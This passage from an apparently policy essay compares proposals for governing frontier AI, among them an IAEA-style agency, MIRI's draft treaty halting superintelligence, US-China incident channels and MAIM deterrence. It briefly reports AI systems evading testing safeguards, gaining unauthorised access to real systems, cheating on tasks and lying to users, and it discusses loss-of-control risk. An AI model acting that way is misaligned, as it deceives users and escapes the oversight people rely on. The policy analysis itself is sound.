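Belfield sees a case for including China, because if every country at the frontier of AI joined, none would have to fear that another was gaining ground by ignoring the rules. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese resentment of the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage.

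An agency of this kind could still do useful work by setting standards for the leading companies and keeping the best chips away from governments with no safety rules. It would do much less about a race between two hostile great powers. Inspectors who never entered a Chinese data centre could not reassure Washington, and Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors from a club of American allies. Belfield points out, however, that his agreement would be milder towards China than the export controls of 2024, which cut off its access to advanced chips, because China could regain that access by accepting verification.

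The last institution he proposes is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. He argues that few others will be able to afford them. By 2030, a single run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4, and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow, and then absorb the remaining projects. It would seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase.

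Belfield believes that the partnership would be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than projects run by a single state or by large technology companies. Allies would prefer a share in the project to being left out of an American one, but China might see little difference between the partnership and the American monopoly project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and co-authors conclude from the Baruch Plan that proposals which lock in one nation's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals. The partnership therefore works against the agency's purpose of reassuring outsiders, and a government could support the agency without supporting the partnership.

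An international agency could also take too long to build. Belfield wanted to begin with what existed in 2024: government AI safety institutes that tested models, a network that connected them, and regular international summits. He thought the full system might take years or decades. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. If a recursion ran as fast as *Superintelligence Strategy* warns it could, an agency that developed at the IAEA's pace would arrive far too late. Belfield's account also relied partly on an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

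### The calls of 2026

By the summer of 2026 some advocates wanted to start with something smaller. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Program, argued in July that the UN was working only on AI's "demand side", meaning its uses and its effects on society. No multilateral body had technical staff who could examine the sites where companies develop frontier models. Britain and the United States had institutes that tested new models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asked why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

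His example was the White House's recent use of an export-control suspension to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

Accascina proposes a small evaluation unit built from existing parts of the UN, such as its International Computing Centre. Companies would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to this unit, which would see models before their release but could not block them. In return, companies would have a safety credential valid worldwide and might avoid separate national deals. This gives them a reason to cooperate while the results are favourable, but much less reason if the unit might publicly report that their newest model is dangerous.

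Accascina responds to doubts that the United States and China would open their laboratories by saying that nuclear safeguards looked just as unlikely in 1953. The IAEA was created four years later because the United States and the Soviet Union each preferred to see what the other was doing. But neither had to accept inspections of its own weapons programme. The precedent shows that two rivals can create an agency to inspect others, which is easier than letting inspectors into the laboratories where they are competing.

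On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch.

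The proposed institution could call a meeting when a model became dangerous enough, but the signatories did not say what the meeting could decide. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Of the five places on which Belfield's chip agreement would depend, only the Netherlands signed, so the group could not impose his main penalty by itself. The United Arab Emirates, one of the countries he expected to object, did sign. That is mildly encouraging, but endorsing a statement is easier than letting inspectors decide how many chips a country can buy.

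Stubb has left the form of the institution open. He told Politico that he personally preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want people to reject the idea merely because of the UN's name, according to the Romanian news site DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the smaller G7 and G20 would take it up. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down AI research. Guterres welcomed it and urged member states to explore such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He had first said three years earlier that only member states could create one.

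Other supporters drew on existing institutions. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, wrote that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü formerly led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. Belfield cited that organisation as evidence that rigorous inspections can work outside the nuclear field.

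A former OECD official argues in *Everyone involved, no one in charge* (IPS Journal) that governments can build institutions quickly when they concentrate on the problem. Her examples are the International Energy Agency, which they set up after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. These examples suggest that an AI agency need not take as long to set up as the IAEA did. She also describes the global minimum tax on companies, an agreement that the OECD brokered in 2021 and that unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States. An AI agency would face the same risk, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

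Experts closer to the talks between Washington and Beijing have asked for less. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* covers recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. They want people, not AI systems, to control any cyberattack on nuclear command networks, and Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards, these measures would not require either country to admit inspectors. They could keep a malfunction from starting a war, but they would not show either country how close the other was to superintelligence.

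### Is the IAEA a good model?

Critics objected to the comparison with the IAEA as soon as people made it in 2023. Some said that the main powers of 1957 agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons, whereas today's governments do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new model will show how serious the threat is. Events partly support him, since the leaders who signed the September statement cited cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But a test of today's model cannot establish how dangerous superintelligence would be, and people disagree most about future systems. Even if governments agreed about the danger, they might still disagree about who should accept limits.

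Another objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield accepts this objection for a finished model, which is only a file, but rejects it for training, which he compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. The comparison supports supervising models before and during training. It is little help once someone has copied or stolen a finished model, so his plan heavily emphasizes information security.

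Some critics add that the IAEA has "already failed". Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations, and that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. The membership figure is weak evidence of success, since membership alone does not bring inspections. A fairer judgement would depend on how the agency has dealt with countries that broke the rules.

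Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He said that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" technically. States may keep their most advanced work secret, and AI has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads fast and can be built into many other systems. Some of these points are stronger against a general ban than against Belfield's agency, which would ignore ordinary users and monitor only the five to ten companies with the largest training runs. Secrecy is a problem for both, because even thorough inspections of declared facilities can miss one that a government has hidden.

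Hatz defends the nuclear analogy differently, arguing that it is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In the years after 1945, governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. She adds that these uses don't require as close a similarity as copying a policy directly would. Her defence justifies studying the IAEA, but Belfield wants to reproduce much of it, so he needs AI to resemble nuclear technology in the ways his plan relies on. Frontier AI must continue to require scarce chips in large buildings, and the countries that control those chips must be willing to withhold them.

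## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

Supporters of a halt treaty think that neither MAIM nor Belfield's agency is enough, because both would let companies keep building stronger models when nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. David Abecassis, the critic of MAIM, co-wrote the draft.

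### Why they want to stop early

The argument begins with alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that training adjusts an AI's billions or trillions of weights until it performs well, without engineers writing its goals line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal from those weights or write one into them. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers who cannot fix these faults will solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence in time, when one failure might be irreversible.

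They object to certification for the same reason. An inspector can check that a company has met a safety standard, but nobody yet knows what standard would make a superintelligence safe.

Waiting for a clearer warning would not help much, because developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have before they train it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. Delay also gives states time to disperse chips and build secret facilities. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they want a halt that covers every country.

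They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds, and all these figures are opinions. But the case for a treaty does not depend on the risk being exactly 10 percent. Governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, and nobody has shown that the risk from superintelligence is that low.

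### The limits on training

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build one. As under Baruch's plan, inspectors would not have to prove a motive.

Articles II, IV and V set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
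|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

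The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their top speed. Someone cheating with that cluster would therefore need about six years to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Belfield's regulators, by contrast, would not have asked about DeepSeek-V3 at all, because their threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more than thirty times what its training used.

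The agreement would let people keep running models they already have, such as DeepSeek-V3. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and recalling them was impossible because developers had released many of them openly. People could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to these models, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek-V3 originally used. The technical body that administers the agreement could permit larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

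The authors call these numbers guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training.

### Chips and research

Under Article V, each member has 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A large data centre could keep its location and owner, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely. Article VI extends monitoring to the factories, so that inspectors can track each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Members could buy chips freely from one another, but non-members would normally get none. Article VII puts inspectors and instruments in the data centres to check that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. If the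 inspectors cannot tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is an awkward case because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft proposes copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

Article VIII restricts research and is probably the hardest part for an open society to accept. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Members could not fund, teach or publish work that the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

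Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without such restrictions the training limits would soon fail. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

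Article IX would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so monitoring the people on large projects is conceivable. They concede that a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

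### Two governments in charge

Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body to run the inspections, propose changes to the limits and keep a list of approved training methods. Its Director-General could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. At first, the council would have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

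The draft treaty solves one of the IAEA's problems, since the two leading powers, the United States and China, would accept limits themselves instead of imposing them on others. It also brings back the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Under Article X, an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole council, so each of the two countries could block inspections on its own territory. If the council consented, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft compensates for the veto by having each of the two run its own intelligence effort, with full access to the technical body's information, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

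### Force against violators

Article XII deals with states that try to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

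These are maiming attacks governed by rules, so the halt treaty still depends on deterrence. Its advantage over MAIM is that members would have agreed in advance on the red line and on what might happen to anyone who crossed it. But the promise not to retaliate would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. The council would review each attack afterwards, yet its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence against an armed attack in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

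Leaving the treaty would be difficult. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A small state might comply under pressure, but the United States or China seems unlikely to hand over its data centres.

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work. That could take decades. Meanwhile, the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, AI companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets.

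They also accept that a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, people would live under surveillance meant to prevent something that was not about to happen.

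The draft may also be too lenient. It lets chips and chip factories survive, so a state that broke the agreement could move quickly. Scrapping them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but the authors decided this would cost too much. They also judged that running the AI systems of August 2025 would probably not speed up superintelligence research much, because those systems were not capable enough. If later systems can do such research, limits on training will no longer be enough.

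The treaty's proponents acknowledge that no government was ready to sign. They outline a gradual route in which Washington and Beijing first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then give notice of large training runs and test ways to verify limits. The full agreement comes only in the fourth stage. This is more realistic than an immediate halt, but it lets research continue during the years when the proponents most want to stop it.

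### The campaign of 2026

The public campaign grew out of an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

In June 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI. He argued that a ban was enforceable because chips were scarce and data centres were visible, and that treaty members could use export controls and sanctions against anyone who defied it. He was also encouraged that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is a poor precedent for a ban on building something, since several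 more countries have acquired nuclear weapons in that time.

In July, Persuasion ran a reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, in which a writer with decades of experience in computing argued that self-improvement always levels off, and that a ban could deprive humanity of new vaccines and other protection against disasters. But progress could level off far above human ability. Losing those protections would be a real drawback, although the draft agreement would still allow specialised medical AI.

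By September the campaign had reached legislatures. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a British bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or sidelining human authorities. A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce before the damage was done, so the bill also lets the government restrict "precursors". The institute's FLOP limits are one attempt to define precursors numerically.

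More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to get little further without government backing. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would also pause other advanced AI research until new safety rules were in place. Both bills would oblige their governments to seek a global treaty, but the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* (Mynet) judged neither likely to become law.

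That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that approaching superintelligence more slowly would not remove the danger. Slower progress could give alignment research more time, as the halt is also meant to do, but pacing does not commit anyone to stop if that research fails. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Time, 23 September 2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

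Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, led by the United States and its allies, to ban superintelligence at home, seek bilateral agreements and deter everyone else, using the West's hold over chips. The institute's draft would instead make China a joint governor of the treaty from the start. Miotti's coalition would be easier to assemble, but export controls do not show what China is doing with the chips it already has or makes itself.

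By November some American politicians wanted to move faster. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

### Would armed forces give it up?

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and supporters of a ban do not deny this. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, the British peer Lord Hunt acknowledged that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. He replied that they could lose control of their own military systems, which is in no nation's interest. Miotti makes the same argument, saying that superintelligence could overpower any government's security forces, including those of the country that built it.

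This argument is a good reply to a general who believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but it will not persuade one who expects to control it. It also hardly addresses weaker systems that could already be valuable for hacking or intelligence work. The 10^24 FLOP limit would also stop countries from training many of these systems.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials facing defeat by a rival might accept the same risk. A halt that also bound the rival would remove much of the reason to accept it, provided each government believed the other had stopped.

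## The case for a national lead with limited agreements

The US government's policy is to stay ahead of China in AI, reject international control, and make agreements with Beijing only where an accident or misunderstanding could hurt both countries. It is not pursuing a halt treaty or an inspection agency.

### Why Washington wants to stay ahead

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and warned against rules that would destroy the technology's potential, VOA reported. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. He was talking about AI in general. His administration calls all AI "superintelligence", or SI, so an American official who uses the word may mean systems that companies already sell.

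The other reason is rivalry with China. Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepts talks with China but says they must not "drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

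This policy has a practical advantage over an agency or a treaty, because the United States can follow it without trusting China or waiting for anyone's consent. A country with a lead can also give up some of it to work on safety. But Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests he does not plan to use the lead this way, and a lead of only a few months would leave little time for safety work. The policy also assumes that China will accept being behind, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt.

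### China's position

Xi Jinping has not offered to slow AI development either. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by the Indian news site Rediff (2026). A government could promise that and still build more capable systems as fast as it can.

Chinese state media give some idea of why Beijing would refuse a slowdown. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, describes American policy as "technology containment" and calls for open international cooperation on AI. Someone who sees export controls as containment would probably see a slowdown the same way, since a freeze at today's level would leave the United States in front. This inference rests on a newspaper commentary, which is weaker evidence than a government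 statement. The Soviet Union had similar grounds to object to the Baruch Plan.

Beijing may also care less about this race than Washington does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. A government that mainly wants useful, less capable AI has less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less reason to accept burdensome limits meant to prevent it.

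### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, they created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz notes that some have compared this channel to the Cold War "red telephone". American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but according to Stan, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

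Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, said in New York on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

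An incident channel can work without inspectors because the sender often wants the other side to know the truth. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But the warning would reveal an embarrassing failure, and perhaps how capable the system was, so officials might delay sending it. Beijing would also have to consider that a deliberate attacker could claim the intrusion was an accident.

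Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's quotation from Xinhua mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. Without a written text, it is hard to say which actions are major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as being involved.

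Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the principle but worried that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help the two governments decide what the incident channel is for.

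VOA and Rediff report no other AI safety results from the Shenzhen meeting, such as a definition of an incident or a shared test for new models. Before that meeting, The Straits Times expected another Trump-Xi summit in December, when the United States hosts the G20 in Miami. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel sees limited prospects for substantive US-Chinese cooperation on military AI. He notes that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield, which limits how much Washington and Beijing could settle alone. This limit matters less for frontier training, which few countries can afford.

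### If China takes the lead

A country that tries to stay ahead also needs a plan in case it falls behind, and Stokes discusses what that plan might involve. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He does not predict that it will arrive, although press coverage presented him as believing it inevitable. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it.

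A country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to passages quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option, which Collins quotes, is to attack with missiles and bombs. Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate.

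His formal recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about bombing. He wants the government to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing in the meantime.

The options resemble MAIM's escalation ladder, but they serve a policy of one-sided coercion. MAIM would restrain both countries, whereas Stokes considers how to stop a Chinese AGI while the United States continues to compete. Holding back would not make China safe, because the United States might then build AGI first. China would have more reason to hide or defend its project, and to prepare similar attacks on American data centres.

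Collins asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. If falling behind justifies an attack, China would seem to be justified, since it is behind now. A Global Times commentary called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. The commentary gives little sign that China would treat a real threat as a reason for mutual restraint, though it does not show how Beijing would respond to one.

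Stokes's own analysis weakens the argument for strikes. He says AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He also allows that AGI might arrive gradually, with no observable moment of arrival. A president who ordered a strike could therefore be risking nuclear war to prevent an advantage that might never follow, without being able to tell when AGI had arrived.

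### Deterring attacks on American AI

Some security specialists want to use deterrence to protect AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 contributors, through interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society and a workshop where experts ranked possible measures. The experts ranked a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, meaning clear government policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. They thought foreign governments posed threats that no AI company could handle alone.

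Twenty or so leaders are a small group for judging a whole field. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that some of their recommendations, such as standards for testing and auditing, could bring the company business. The examples they give don't include the deterrence strategy, so this conflict of interest gives less reason to doubt its first place. The strategy was not among the top six measures for value for money.

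This kind of deterrence undermines MAIM, which depends on American projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Washington could try to make an exception for a dangerous project, but would then have to admit that some attacks on American companies were acceptable.

### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

A country that insists on leading could try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They cite researchers who doubt that AI will produce a decisive strategic advantage, but fear of one could be enough to provoke an attack. They argue that reassurance would serve American interests because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

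The promise would have to cover private companies as well as the armed forces. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Reassurance would not have to be perfect. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain one, or that it would use one to trample the rival. If, for illustration, the rival gave each step an even chance, assuming the previous steps had happened, its estimated chance of being trampled would be one in eight. An American promise that halved the probability of the last step would reduce this to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

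Patell and Guest's main difficulty is that a government planning to dominate others has every reason to seem peaceful until it can. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 30 to any American government, and that dominating China is worth another 100 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would pay up to 30 now to prove its good intentions, but an aggressive government would pay up to 130, so the payment would prove nothing. A penalty due only if the government broke its promise would work better, but it would have to exceed 100 to stop the aggressive government. Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to four kinds of costly signal:

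| Signal | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Voters may not mind, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps the promise | The deposit might have to be enormous, and there is little precedent |

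They add that a government's conduct today is a poor guide to what it would do with vastly more power, and that a penalty that looks large now might look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Leaders can also be replaced or change their minds. Regular diplomacy can help because it renews the promise and gives rivals fresh evidence of American intentions, but a government gives up nothing by making private assurances. By this standard, the spoken understanding in Shenzhen is weak evidence of restraint.

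A stronger option is to make it impossible to use AI to trample on other countries. Developers could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities or reliably refuses to use them. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. But models do not refuse reliably, and even a model that refused to design a weapon might help with ordinary science that led to one, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

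Rivals would also have to check the promise, which would require evidence about every powerful AI system they knew of and evidence that the United States had no others. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. The Trump administration would probably regard that as the kind of international control it rejects. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, and more feasible while its rivals remained unsure. They think several measures together might be enough, but Washington would have to offer them before its lead became obvious.

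## Can states agree on a forbidden step and see it being taken?

MAIM, an inspection agency and a halt treaty all depend on states recognising a dangerous AI project in time to stop it. States have to agree on, or at least understand, which act is forbidden, and notice when someone commits it. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the halt treaty, thinks this is MAIM's weakest point.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he drew on the literature on deterrence, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, for a checklist of seven conditions:

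1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate the line clearly.
4. They are believably able to carry out their threat.
5. They are believably willing to carry it out.
6. The threat would cost the state more than it could gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

The last four conditions concern the threat itself. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, but he calls the lack of a workable red line MAIM's major problem.

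### Intelligence recursion as the line

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not define one exact forbidden step. Hendrycks later gave the example, on X, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thought rivals could detect and disrupt such an effort.

This line describes an activity, which is easier to discuss than a level of intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too empty a threshold. The line also permits ordinary development, because their definition of recursion excludes research in which AI only assists people. But Hendrycks calls recursion the "most credible path" to superintelligence, which implies there may be others. A state that kept a few people in charge of the research might reach superintelligence without crossing the line.

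Abecassis also objects that a state waiting for a recursion is reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An AI that writes software by itself is acceptable under MAIM, but the same AI might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice the change and respond between those two stages.

Progress toward the line is also gradual. Strategists call it "salami slicing" when an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response, and Abecassis sees the same problem in Ukraine and Taiwan. If AI did half of a company's research this month and slightly more the next, no single month's increase would seem to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

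States could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible. Abecassis thinks this would help, but not enough. A company that trains a model to write better software for its customers will probably also make it better at AI research. The company can therefore move towards a recursion without intending to, and a rule broad enough to prevent this would also stop much of the progress that *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to permit.

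A limit based on abilities is also hard to apply because, as the halt treaty's drafters stress, abilities are difficult to predict before training. They can also keep growing after the main training run, through further training or software that lets the model use tools and work on long tasks, so a model that seemed safe when experts tested it might not stay safe. Developers themselves face these problems, and a foreign government would have to solve them from a distance.

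### The circularity problem

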